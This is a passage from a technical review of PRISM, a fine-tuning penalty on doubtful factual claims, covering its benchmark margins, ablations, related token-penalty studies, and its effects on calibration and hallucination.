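The paired margins may still be too wide, since two models trained from the same base on the same answers probably agree more often than Wang's typical pair. If the two Llama models disagreed on only 10% of the PopQA questions, or 140 of them, the standard error of the difference would be about √140, or 12 questions. PRISM's lead of 22 questions would still fall just within the resulting margin of 23.

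The same arithmetic applies to the general tests. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, and if Xu and colleagues used all of them, Llama's 3-point drop is well outside the unpaired margin of 1.2 points. HumanEval, the programming test, has only 164 problems. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% on it must differ by about 8 points to be told apart, even in a paired comparison, so Llama's 7-point gain is not clear evidence of improvement. For Llama, the evidence that PRISM lowered general knowledge is stronger than the evidence that it improved any of the factual scores.

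### One training run per method

Sampling error does not include the variation between training runs, which also made the weight sweep hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the size of this variation in their experiment is unknown.

Variation between random seeds can be larger than most of the gains in question. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the standard deviation across five seeds was about 4.3 points on a test of whether a text implies a statement, but under 0.3 on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. If the factual average had a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, about the size of the gain on Llama.

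This seems to matter for the SFT run on Qwen3-8B, which scored 3.6 points lower on PopQA and 15 points lower on IFEval than the SFT run on the smaller Qwen3-4B. SEAL, NOVA and PRISM all avoided the drop. On Qwen3-8B, they scored between 58.5 and 60.8 on PopQA and between 61.0 and 61.9 on IFEval.

Plain SFT may harm this model on this data, with all three methods preventing the harm, or the one SFT run may have turned out badly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a bad run among three models trained identically except for the seed, which averaged 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on Greek reasoning questions. The weak one also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. That experiment trained small added matrices on a different type of model, so it can't show how often full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B would go wrong. But its weak run had both low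 accuracy and poor instruction following, as the Qwen3-8B baseline does.

The results on the other two base models make it less likely that SFT is generally weak. SFT and SEAL had the same IFEval score on Qwen3-4B, and SFT had the highest IFEval score of the four methods on Llama. Two or three more SFT runs on Qwen3-8B would settle the question.

Until someone does them, the gain of 2.75 points is best read as an upper estimate. If SFT on Qwen3-8B had merely matched the smaller model's PopQA score, its factual average would have been 74.20 and PRISM's lead 1.53. Comparing PRISM with SEAL and NOVA avoids the doubtful run. PRISM leads them by 0.69 and 0.84 points on the factual average, but both leads are smaller than the paired rule's margin of about 1.0, so this experiment can't rank the three methods on Qwen3-8B.

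The PRISM result on Qwen3-4B also has a selection problem. It comes from the λ = 0.1 run in the weight sweep, which Xu and colleagues judged the best of four penalized runs on these same tests. The factual averages of those four runs have a mean of 74.01, the same as plain SFT's score. Choosing the best of several noisy runs would produce a gain about as large as PRISM's even if the penalty did nothing. The results on the other two base models are free of this bias if Xu and colleagues used λ = 0.1 there without further tuning, but they don't say whether they did.

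The best evidence for PRISM is that all three factual averages rose, as did eight of the nine individual scores. If the scores were independent and each equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise about 2% of the time. But they are not independent, because a single good or bad training run affects all three tests for that model. If each base model is counted once, all three would rise by chance one time in eight. A small benefit on retrieval-grounded questions is plausible, but it could be anywhere from nearly zero to a few points.

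### Removing one component at a time

Xu and colleagues also trained two partial versions of PRISM on Qwen3-4B. One lacks what they call model-aware reallocation, which includes the gated penalty, and the other lacks knowledge masking.

| Version | HHEM | PopQA | TriviaQA | Factual average | IFEval | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 94.53 | 58.54 | 68.95 | 74.01 | 60.81 | 75.35 |
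| Full PRISM | 95.03 | 59.54 | 68.90 | 74.49 | 63.40 | 77.06 |
| Without model-aware reallocation | 94.83 | 58.54 | 68.14 | 73.84 | 61.74 | 74.99 |
| Without the knowledge mask | 94.04 | 59.97 | 68.97 | 74.33 | 52.31 | 72.97 |

The PRISM paper concludes that masking and reallocation complement each other, with masking locating the correction and reallocation making it precise. The factual scores are too close to support this. The four averages span 0.65 points, and the paired margin of error for a difference between two of them is about 1.0. The version without the mask did slightly better than full PRISM on both question sets and did worse only on HHEM, by 10 summaries.

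The only large difference was on IFEval, where removing the mask lowered the score by 11 points, or 60 prompts. Masking may protect instruction following, but IFEval scores varied by similar amounts in the weight sweep, so a single run can't show that removing the mask caused the drop.

Xu and colleagues don't make clear what they removed in the partial versions. "Without model-aware reallocation" could mean masking with no penalty, or a penalty on every marked token with no gates to limit it. Their remark that the correction becomes less targeted fits the second reading better. "Without the knowledge mask" is also ambiguous, because they don't make clear whether the mask removes risky spans from the SFT loss or only selects the tokens to penalize.

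A developer can't tell from these results whether the complement loss adds anything to simply not training on doubtful claims. Results for the stand-alone masking method, which leaves out risky spans and adds no penalty, could have partly answered this. Xu and colleagues list it among the methods they compare, but their main results have no row for it. It may be the same run as the version without model-aware reallocation. If so, masking did no better than plain SFT on Qwen3-4B, and there is no such comparison for the two larger models, where PRISM's gains were bigger.

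### What nobody has measured yet

Xu and colleagues report neither token probabilities nor calibration error, so the experiment doesn't measure confidence. A model that gave the same answers with much less confidence would get the same scores on these tests.

The PRISM experiments also included no closed-book test of facts. Kaplan and colleagues found forgetting when models answered from memory, and supplying passages can hide it, especially on PopQA. A partial check, which would need no further training, is to report separately the PopQA questions whose top five passages don't contain the answer. If the search results match those of Wang and colleagues, these make up about 31% of the questions, or some 440. A right answer to one of them must come from memory or a lucky guess, so the separate results would show whether PRISM helps a model remember facts or read passages.

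The reason PRISM would improve reading is unclear, because the penalty acts on claims in chat answers that the model learns to write without sources. One possible explanation is that a model with less confidence in its memory gives more weight to the passages. An experimenter could test this by supplying passages that contradict the answers the model gives from memory and counting how often it follows the passages. The test would also show a drawback, since a model that relies more on its passages will repeat more of their errors.

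The benchmarks also don't show whether the model writes fewer false sentences that build on an earlier false one in a long answer. PRISM tracks how a doubtful claim in one sentence affects the sentences that depend on it, but the two question sets need only a name or a short phrase as an answer, and HHEM scores summaries of a supplied text. In one part of Asai and colleagues' procedure, models write biographies and an automatic method checks each claim. That would be a suitable starting point, but Xu and colleagues didn't adopt it.

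They don't report refusals either. On PopQA and TriviaQA, "I don't know" scores the same as a confident wrong answer. This scoring could hide a benefit of PRISM if the penalty makes the model admit ignorance more often. It also puts SEAL at a disadvantage, since SEAL trains the model to decline to answer when unsure.

As of early December 2026, PRISM appears to have no replication, later version or public code. *Probing Reasoning, Instruction, and Source Memory in LLM Hallucinations*, a benchmark also called PRISM and also from April 2026, is unrelated. A replication would have to rebuild the annotations, because Xu and colleagues don't describe the risk scoring in enough detail to copy it. Testing only the loss would take less work. A developer could insert known false claims into a few thousand answers, mark those claims exactly, and train separate models with the penalty, with masking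 alone and with plain SFT, using several seeds for each.

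## Results from penalising target tokens in other settings

Other researchers have trained language models to make chosen tokens less likely, and several report larger gains than Xu and colleagues found with PRISM. In most of these experiments, the researchers wanted the model to stop writing the penalized token. PRISM lowers the model's confidence in a token but is meant to keep that token as the model's first choice, so the other results apply to PRISM only to a limited extent.

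### Unfaithful spans in summaries

*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to PRISM's design. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarized news articles and chat dialogues, producing 111,897 training summaries. GPT-4o marked every span inconsistent with the source text. The 64,219 summaries without marks became good examples. The other 47,678 became bad examples, and only their marked tokens entered the training loss.

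The baseline was ordinary SFT on the good summaries alone. Gradient ascent, unlikelihood training and task vector negation also used the marked spans. Unlikelihood training has the same formula as the complement loss. Task vector negation fine-tunes one copy of the model on good summaries and another on bad ones, then adds the good copy's parameter changes to the original model and subtracts the bad copy's. Each method gives the bad examples a weight of ε and the good ones a weight of 1 − ε.

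The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SAMSum, the set of chat dialogues.

| Method | ε | G-Eval | AlignScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on good summaries | none | 4.581 | 0.900 | −3.143 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 4.641 | 0.918 | −3.158 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.5 | 4.749 | 0.918 | −3.198 |
| Task vector negation | 0.3 | 4.760 | 0.928 | −3.213 |

Higher is better in all three columns. G-Eval is GPT-4o's rating, out of 5, of how consistent a summary is with its source. AlignScore comes from a separate model trained to compare two texts. BARTScore is the log-probability that a third model, BART, assigns to the source text given the summary.

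Unlikelihood training raised G-Eval for all four models on all three datasets, by 0.06 to 0.24 points. Gradient ascent never raised it by more than 0.06, and task vector negation lowered the smallest model's rating on all three datasets. Because GPT-4o both marked the spans and rated the results, some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's biases. But unlikelihood training also raised AlignScore in all twelve cases, so the improvement is probably real. The baseline already excluded every summary with a marked span, so this is also an improvement over filtering.

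BARTScore fell in eight of the twelve comparisons on SAMSum. Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalties caused this by lowering token probabilities. That explanation is doubtful, partly because unlikelihood training raised BARTScore in nine of its twelve cases. The probabilities in BARTScore also come from BART, which Huang and colleagues did not train, so the score can't measure whether the fine-tuned models became less confident.

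### Why gradient ascent broke down

Unlikelihood training still improved the summaries at ε = 0.7, where a bad example has more than twice the weight of a good one. Gradient ascent helped only when ε was about 0.01. At larger values, the models could no longer write coherent text.

The two gradients explain the contrast. Unlikelihood training pushes less on a marked token as its probability falls, while gradient ascent pushes hardest once the model has stopped writing the token. The upward push from the good summaries fades as the model learns them, so the gradient ascent penalty makes up a growing share of each update.

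In a simplified case with only two tokens, the penalised token's probability p shrinks roughly as 1/t after t steps of unlikelihood training, but exponentially under gradient ascent. This evidence that −log(1 − p) is stable should carry over to factual spans in SFT, because it depends on the formula and not on the type of text.

The gains in accuracy carry over less well to recalling facts such as birthplaces, because a summarizing model has the right answer in its input and a model working from memory does not. In one test dialogue, Robert asks Pam to text him the address of a shop that sells balloons. The baseline model wrote that Robert would provide the address, while the model trained with unlikelihood loss wrote that he requested it. Lowering the probability of the wrong verb shifted probability to one that the dialogue supported.

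### Penalizing low-quality tokens in SFT data

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting*, applied a penalty to ordinary instruction data. They first fine-tuned a copy of the base model on a separate sample of the data, to serve as a reference model. Each token in the main training set then got a quality score:

quality = loss under the base model − loss under the reference model

A high score means that a little fine-tuning made the token easier to predict. The 70% of tokens with the highest scores got ordinary SFT, and the other 30% got gradient ascent:

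loss = (mean SFT loss on high-quality tokens) − λ(t) × (mean SFT loss on low-quality tokens)

The weight λ(t) rose steadily from zero to about 0.25 over the run. The table gives average scores on five tests of truthfulness, reading, logic and arithmetic.

| Model | SFT on all tokens | Low-quality tokens left out | Low-quality tokens penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.37 | 32.35 | 34.86 |
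| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.90 | 48.78 | 52.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.02 | 55.06 | 59.27 |

Each figure is the mean of three training runs, with a standard deviation below half a point, so chance differences between runs don't explain the gains. The PRISM experiments did not include the comparison between the last two columns. Leaving tokens out worked best when it removed half of them, and the table uses that setting. When both methods acted on the same 30% of tokens in the 3B model, the penalty led by 3.8 points.

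Gradient ascent did not ruin these models, and the schedule probably helped. The learning rate fell towards zero as the penalty's weight rose, so their product peaked halfway through the run, at one sixteenth of its value for a full-strength penalty at the starting learning rate. With a constant weight, the best average for the 3B model was just under 50.

The benchmark closest to a factual test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.5% after SFT, 52.4% with the low-quality tokens left out and 58.4% with the penalty. Taheri and colleagues don't specify how they scored it. One common method measures how much probability the model assigns to true answers from a prepared list. A general loss of confidence could change that score without changing the model's factual knowledge.

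Some of the gains in other tests seem to have little to do with removing bad information. Qwen 2.5 3B solved 13% of simple arithmetic problems before fine-tuning, 38% after SFT, 81% with the low-quality tokens left out and 87% with the penalty. General instruction data is unlikely to have taught the model that much arithmetic. The model more likely had the skill already, and training changed the form of its answers.

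The quality score also does not measure truth. If both the base and reference models give "Graz" a probability of 0.02 as Ilse Varga's birthplace, its score is zero. The true answer, "Linz", would also score zero if both models gave it that probability. The method can therefore penalise a true but obscure fact as readily as a false one. Its results show that penalising some SFT tokens can work better than ignoring them, but do not show that this is true for unsupported claims.

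### Training on wrong answers alone

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer. Training usually makes right solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two parts. Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, show the share it solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts:

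| Solutions used in training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right ones only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong ones only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (the PPO method) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Training on wrong solutions alone produced nearly all of the gain. For each token in a wrong solution, the method lowers that token's logit in proportion to p(1 − p) and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its probability. A complement loss divides its upward push in the same way. Training on wrong solutions worked because the model's other guesses were good. Even before training, it found the right answer at least once in 256 attempts for 96.9% of the problems. But a model that never learned where Varga was born does not have the right answer among its guesses.

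The program can detect a wrong final answer but not which token caused the error, so the penalty applies to every token in the solution, including correct steps and ordinary words. The factor 1 − p limits the effect on many of these tokens because it weakens the penalty when the model assigns a token high probability. A complement loss penalises high-probability tokens most strongly, so it depends much more on accurate labels for which tokens are wrong.

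The factor p comes from sampling. In the loss that Zhu and colleagues used for training, the push on a token in a sampled solution starts at about 1 − p, as in gradient ascent, but the model rarely samples unlikely tokens, so the loss rarely penalises them. Huang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to fixed summaries, which kept penalising the same tokens however unlikely they became. SFT data is also fixed, so the penalty itself has to shrink as a token becomes less likely.

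Even with this protection, training only on wrong solutions is fragile. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of updates, and avoided this by adding the right solutions back at a tenth of the weight. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained three models on wrong solutions alone. A mathematics model improved, a model already trained to reason got worse, and Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and drifted into garbled text. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two runs with identical settings that gave wrong solutions most of the weight. One stayed fairly stable and the other collapsed after about 78 steps.

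Tang and colleagues found that when they strengthened the penalty on the 20% of wrong-solution tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, the model's probabilities became more evenly spread. Strengthening the penalty on the least likely 20% made them more concentrated. This supports penalizing only tokens the model already favors, as PRISM's preference gate does, at least where the goal is to reduce confidence.

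### A penalty that works without locating errors

*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined a gate with a version of the unlikelihood loss. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and two frozen copies of the original model compute the probability of each token. One copy is given only the problem. The other is also given a prompt meant to make it reason badly, such as an instruction to be careless. The loss penalises a token only if the bad prompt makes it more likely, and in proportion to the increase.

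Pei and colleagues replaced −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), arguing that the original formula makes gradients explode on confident tokens such as punctuation. The original loss does grow without limit as p approaches 1, but its gradient with respect to the token's logit stays bounded. A more useful warning is that training collapsed at around step 120 when they removed a term that keeps the model close to its original probabilities.

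The full method raised average scores on seven mathematics tests by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B Qwen3 models. But on the 4B model, irrelevant Wikipedia articles worked about as well as prompts for bad reasoning, so the benefit may not depend on finding actual errors. The same could be true of PRISM. A replication could test this by including a run that applies the penalty to randomly chosen factual spans. If that run did as well as one with real risk scores, the annotation would not be responsible for the gain.

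### Removing a token and softening it

In the summary experiments, the loss only pushes the marked tokens down. PRISM, at least according to its published objective, applies both SFT and the penalty to the same token. The table shows the resulting push on that token's logit at several probabilities. It leaves out the gates, and only the last row includes weighting.

| Training at the penalized token | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
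|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| Unlikelihood training | −0.99 | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Negative reinforcement, averaged over samples | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| SFT with complement loss, λ′ = 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.44 | +0.89 |

The first three methods always push the token's probability down, so another token can eventually replace it. SFT combined with a complement loss pushes the probability back up when it falls below the resting point, so the model keeps the claim.

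PRISM's consistency gate is deliberately designed to stop the penalty from moving another token above the label token. Xu and colleagues argue that such a change would train the model towards a different continuation from the one in the training answer. Correcting an unfaithful summary requires a different continuation. Huang and colleagues generated their training summaries at a temperature of 0.01, so each model almost always wrote its most probable token. To correct such a summary, training has to move another token into first place, which the gate is meant to prevent.

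The gains in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much PRISM can achieve. A penalty that removes tokens can directly change what the model writes, while one that only reduces the model's confidence in them mainly changes how often a sampled answer differs from the most probable one.

A developer who wants to remove a false claim could follow the summary experiments more closely by leaving the marked tokens out of the SFT loss, applying −log(1 − p) to them and dropping the consistency gate. The outcome would then depend on the model's second most likely answer. In the example of Ilse Varga, the model would answer "Vienna" instead of "Graz", which is also wrong.

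## Telling better accuracy from lower confidence

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so a penalty that leaves the label token in first place, as PRISM's is meant to, doesn't change the output at that position. A gain in greedy accuracy would have to come from effects on other inputs or from less damage to stored knowledge. If the model samples its tokens, the change in their probabilities can also affect accuracy directly.

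### Where a gain in accuracy could come from

Every training example updates the same parameters, so a penalty on one claim can change the model's answer to a different question. If a right answer and a wrong one have nearly equal probability, the update may switch which is more likely, either correcting an error or introducing one.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) saw similar effects in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* with a related method, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly on training examples it already knows. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on open-ended questions from the HotpotQA dataset. On two multiple-choice science tests, the model scored 10.8 and 11.8 points higher than one trained with plain SFT. On four other subjects, the differences ranged from −1.5 to +1.0 points. When they fine-tuned on medical questions instead, the two science scores were almost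 the same as with plain SFT. Softening can therefore change answers far from the training data, but the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on that data. Detecting the effect requires greedy decoding and questions that share no facts with the training answers.

A complement loss might also protect stored knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues found that models forgot old facts roughly in proportion to the new ones they learned, and a complement loss stops the learning of a doubtful claim a little early. The possible benefit is limited. Raising a label's probability from 5% to 99% increases its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 7.5, while stopping at 89% increases them by 5.1. If the damage grows with the total increase, stopping at 89% avoids about a third of it, and only for claims that plain SFT would have raised to 99%. Few new claims would get that far in a single pass over the data. If the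 effect exists, greedy accuracy should be higher on closed-book questions about facts that the base model knew and the training data doesn't mention.

With sampling, by contrast, the model writes each token about as often as its assigned probability. In the earlier five-city example with λ′ = 0.12, sampled accuracy rose by 1.4 points as the true city's probability went from 1.0% to 2.4%. If "Graz" had been true and wrongly marked as risky, sampled accuracy would have fallen by 6.7 points. With these numbers, more than 83% of the penalized claims must be false for sampled accuracy to improve overall. The threshold is 62% if the true answer is always the runner-up. Given the error rates of Obeso and colleagues' annotator, only 36% to 58% of penalized claims would be false.

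Xu and colleagues used the same decoding settings for every method but don't say whether the models sampled. Scoring the same model with both greedy and sampled decoding would separate the effect of sampling from the others.

### How softening can spoil calibration

Suppose a claim can take only two values, A and B, and that the training answers give A in a fraction π of the cases that look alike to the model. Let p be the model's probability for A. If the complement loss acts on every label with effective weight λ′, the expected loss is

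−[π + λ′(1 − π)] log p − [(1 − π) + λ′π] log(1 − p)

and it is lowest at

p = [π + λ′(1 − π)] / (1 + λ′)

With λ′ = 0, which is plain SFT, p equals π. This makes the loss a proper scoring rule, meaning that it is lowest, on average, when the predicted probability matches the true one (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *ConfTuner*). The complement term removes this property. With λ′ = 0.1, a true frequency of 0.90 gives p = 0.91/1.1, or about 0.83, and a claim that is always true gives p of about 0.91. PRISM's preference gate barely changes the first result, giving p = 0.9/1.09, which is also about 0.83.

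In this two-outcome case, the combined loss is equivalent to label smoothing. Label smoothing of strength ε trains the model towards a probability of 1 − ε/2 for the label and ε/2 for the other value. Dividing the combined loss by 1 + λ′ gives the label-smoothing loss with ε/2 = λ′/(1 + λ′), so a λ′ of 0.1 corresponds to an ε of 0.18. With more than two outcomes, the methods distribute the probability taken from the label differently, but both lower the label's probability by an amount that doesn't depend on whether the model was overconfident.

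### One hundred questions

Calibration error alone can't distinguish better accuracy from lower confidence, as the following example shows. A model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Of the 50 answers it is more confident in, 40 are right, compared with 20 of the other 50.

| Model | Confidence, first 50 | Confidence, other 50 | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
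| Overconfident | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 80% |
| The same model, softened | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 80% |
| Well calibrated | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 80% |
| The same model, softened | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 80% |
| Equal confidence in every answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 60% |

Softening almost halves the calibration error of the overconfident model and more than quadruples that of the well-calibrated one, but neither model answers more questions correctly.

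AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,200 of them and ties in 1,000, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 500)/2,400 = 0.71.

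Coverage is the share of questions a system answers when it withholds its least confident answers. At 50% coverage, the first four models answer only the half of the questions they are most confident about, and they get 80% of those right. The last model has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

### What label smoothing does in practice

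No one has published calibration results for a complement loss on factual spans, so label smoothing offers the closest evidence. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing of strength 0.1. These are their MMLU results after training on data from the Tulu 3 project:

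| Model | Accuracy, plain SFT | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, plain SFT | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.1% | 2.0% |

Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, average expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU fell from 17.1% to 4.4%, while average accuracy stayed at 59.2%. The paper's results on another test, HellaSwag, are less reliable because two different models trained on Alpaca have identical figures throughout.

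Smoothing helped much less with the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama models. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, and smoothing doesn't help an underconfident model.

A follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect in other languages. On a test in 42 languages, plain SFT raised the ECE of Gemma 2 2B from 5.1% to 31.7%. With smoothing, ECE was 4.4% and accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. On a harder test in 29 languages, the benefit was sometimes small. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on one dataset, ECE was 15.9% without smoothing and 15.3% with it. That model's accuracy was 9 points higher with smoothing, but accuracy changed by less than 2 points in the other five combinations of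 model and dataset, so a difference between training runs is a more likely cause than smoothing.

These results show that softening a model's predictions can repair calibration without improving accuracy. They all come from multiple-choice tests and from smoothing applied to every token, so they leave open what happens when a model recalls names and dates in its own words.

Smoothing can also make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained image models with different amounts of smoothing and had them withhold uncertain predictions. On ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the models answered everything. But when errors were limited to 1% of accepted predictions, the smoothed models could answer for almost none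 of the images.

The gradients suggest a cause. With K classes, label smoothing adds a downward push of ε(1 − 1/K) on the logit of the model's top choice when that choice matches the label, and a tiny upward push of ε/K when it doesn't. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence more on right predictions than on wrong ones.

The same reasoning applies to a gated complement loss, which also lowers the probability of the top choice only when that choice matches the marked label. The penalty should improve the ranking if the marked labels are false, because it lowers confidence in errors, but should worsen it if many of them are true, because it then lowers confidence in right answers. Poor risk labels would therefore show up in AUROC, even though calibration error could still improve.

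Another question is which training examples to soften. Wang, Shi and colleagues varied the mix of known and unknown facts in the training data and found that the known facts caused most of the overconfidence. With known facts, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. With unknown facts, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for known facts.

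They then applied smoothing only to the examples that seemed familiar to the model. On one science test, ECE fell from 11.2% to 2.5%, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. Smoothing every example reduced accuracy. A complement loss selects claims that lack support, many of which will be unfamiliar to the model, so the loss may miss the examples that inflate confidence most. PRISM's preference gate reduces this mismatch somewhat.

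### The argument that SFT already favors calibration

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, dispute the idea that SFT makes models overconfident. Minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch) between the distribution of training answers and the model's distribution, so the model's probabilities should approach the frequencies in the data. They blame overconfidence on reinforcement learning and preference training, which favor the best-scoring answer regardless of how common it is.

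*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) presents a related argument about pretraining. Training has not reached a minimum if the loss would fall after multiplying all of the model's higher probabilities by a common factor and rescaling the distribution to sum to one. A model near a minimum therefore can't be badly miscalibrated in this sense.

Xie, Liu and Yao tested their view on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained it further in three ways and averaged the results over seven tasks:

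| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 16.3% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (the GRPO method) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 13.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 81.3% | 0.785 | 11.7% |

On closed-book TriviaQA, SFT lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%, but made the model's confidence a much better indicator of whether its answers were correct. AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908, and ECE fell from 25.5% to 5.0%.

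That improvement made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to retrieve passages. A system that retrieved them only when the SFT model's confidence was below 0.7 did so for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain of always retrieving them. With the original model, changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 barely altered how often the system retrieved passages, because most confidence values were close to 0 or 1.

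The experiment doesn't show that ordinary SFT is safe. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. On TriviaQA, "confidence" meant the probability of "Yes" when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was right. Ordinary instruction data doesn't include such questions.

The mathematical argument applies to text that resembles the training data, and repeated passes over answers that each occur once will still push the probabilities of their tokens towards 100%. The multilingual results for Gemma are a counterexample that involves only SFT, since that model started from a base version with no reinforcement learning. SFT can therefore repair or damage calibration, depending on the starting model and the data.

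### Why a calibrated model makes up facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibration and accuracy can conflict. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose a training set has 100,000 true statements of this kind, and 20,000 of them occur exactly once. Their share of the total, 20%, is the monofact rate. By a standard statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate, it is also roughly the chance that the next true statement will be one the training set lacks. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of those are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In general,

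hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − small terms

In this example, the small terms add up to about 0.02. If the model's miscalibration were 0.05, at least 13% of its statements would be false.

The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors and that the model generates text without a prompt. It defines calibration by comparing the probability the model assigns to each statement with how often such statements occur in real text, which differs from what ECE measures. The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Facts that occur many times don't raise it, and a miscalibrated model can have a hallucination rate below it, for example by repeating only statements from its training data.

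Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether deliberate miscalibration reduces hallucination. They fine-tuned small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and controlled how often each one occurred. Models hallucinated more when the training data contained more monofacts, which are facts that appear only once. In the final third of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This increased miscalibration in T5-Small and reduced hallucination in freely generated text by about 40%. Accuracy on prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

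The result depended on the type of model. T5 processes its input with a separate encoder, while GPT-2, like most current language models, does not. In the two GPT-2 models, repeating examples at the end increased hallucination, and repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8 to 10%. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide for current models.

Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition reduces hallucination by concentrating probability on facts the model has learned well, so the model samples fewer uncertain statements, most of which are false. A complement loss moves probability in the opposite direction, so it should increase hallucination in sampled text when the label is true. They trained only on statements they treated as true, so their results don't cover false labels.

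Miscalibration can also increase factual errors, and the bound doesn't imply otherwise. For example, a model that is underconfident about well-known facts will sample false alternatives to them more often.

### An experiment to separate the two outcomes

The replication outlined earlier, which compares the complement loss with masking alone and with plain SFT over several seeds, also needs plain SFT with temperature scaling as a control, which takes almost no extra work. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities out but keeps the tokens ranked in the same order, so greedy answers don't change. The developer chooses T on a separate set of questions.

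For a single token, the control can come very close to the complement loss. The table applies both to the earlier five-city example:

| City | Before | Complement loss, λ′ = 0.12 | Temperature scaling, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz (label, false) | 0.960 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| Vienna (false) | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.046 |
| Linz (true) | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.027 |

Temperature scaling lowers confidence in Graz about as much as the complement loss does and gives slightly more probability to the right answer, but it treats every claim alike. If the complement loss has any advantage, it should be that it lowers confidence in doubtful claims more than in sound ones, which would show up in AUROC.

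The questions used to choose T must resemble the test questions. When Wang, Shi and colleagues chose T on HotpotQA and applied it to a multiple-choice science test, ECE rose from 12.7% to 40.7%.

The experiment should include these measurements:

- **Closed-book accuracy**, reported separately for facts the base model knew and facts it answered correctly only some of the time. With 2,000 questions and a score near 60%, the margin of error is about 2 points.
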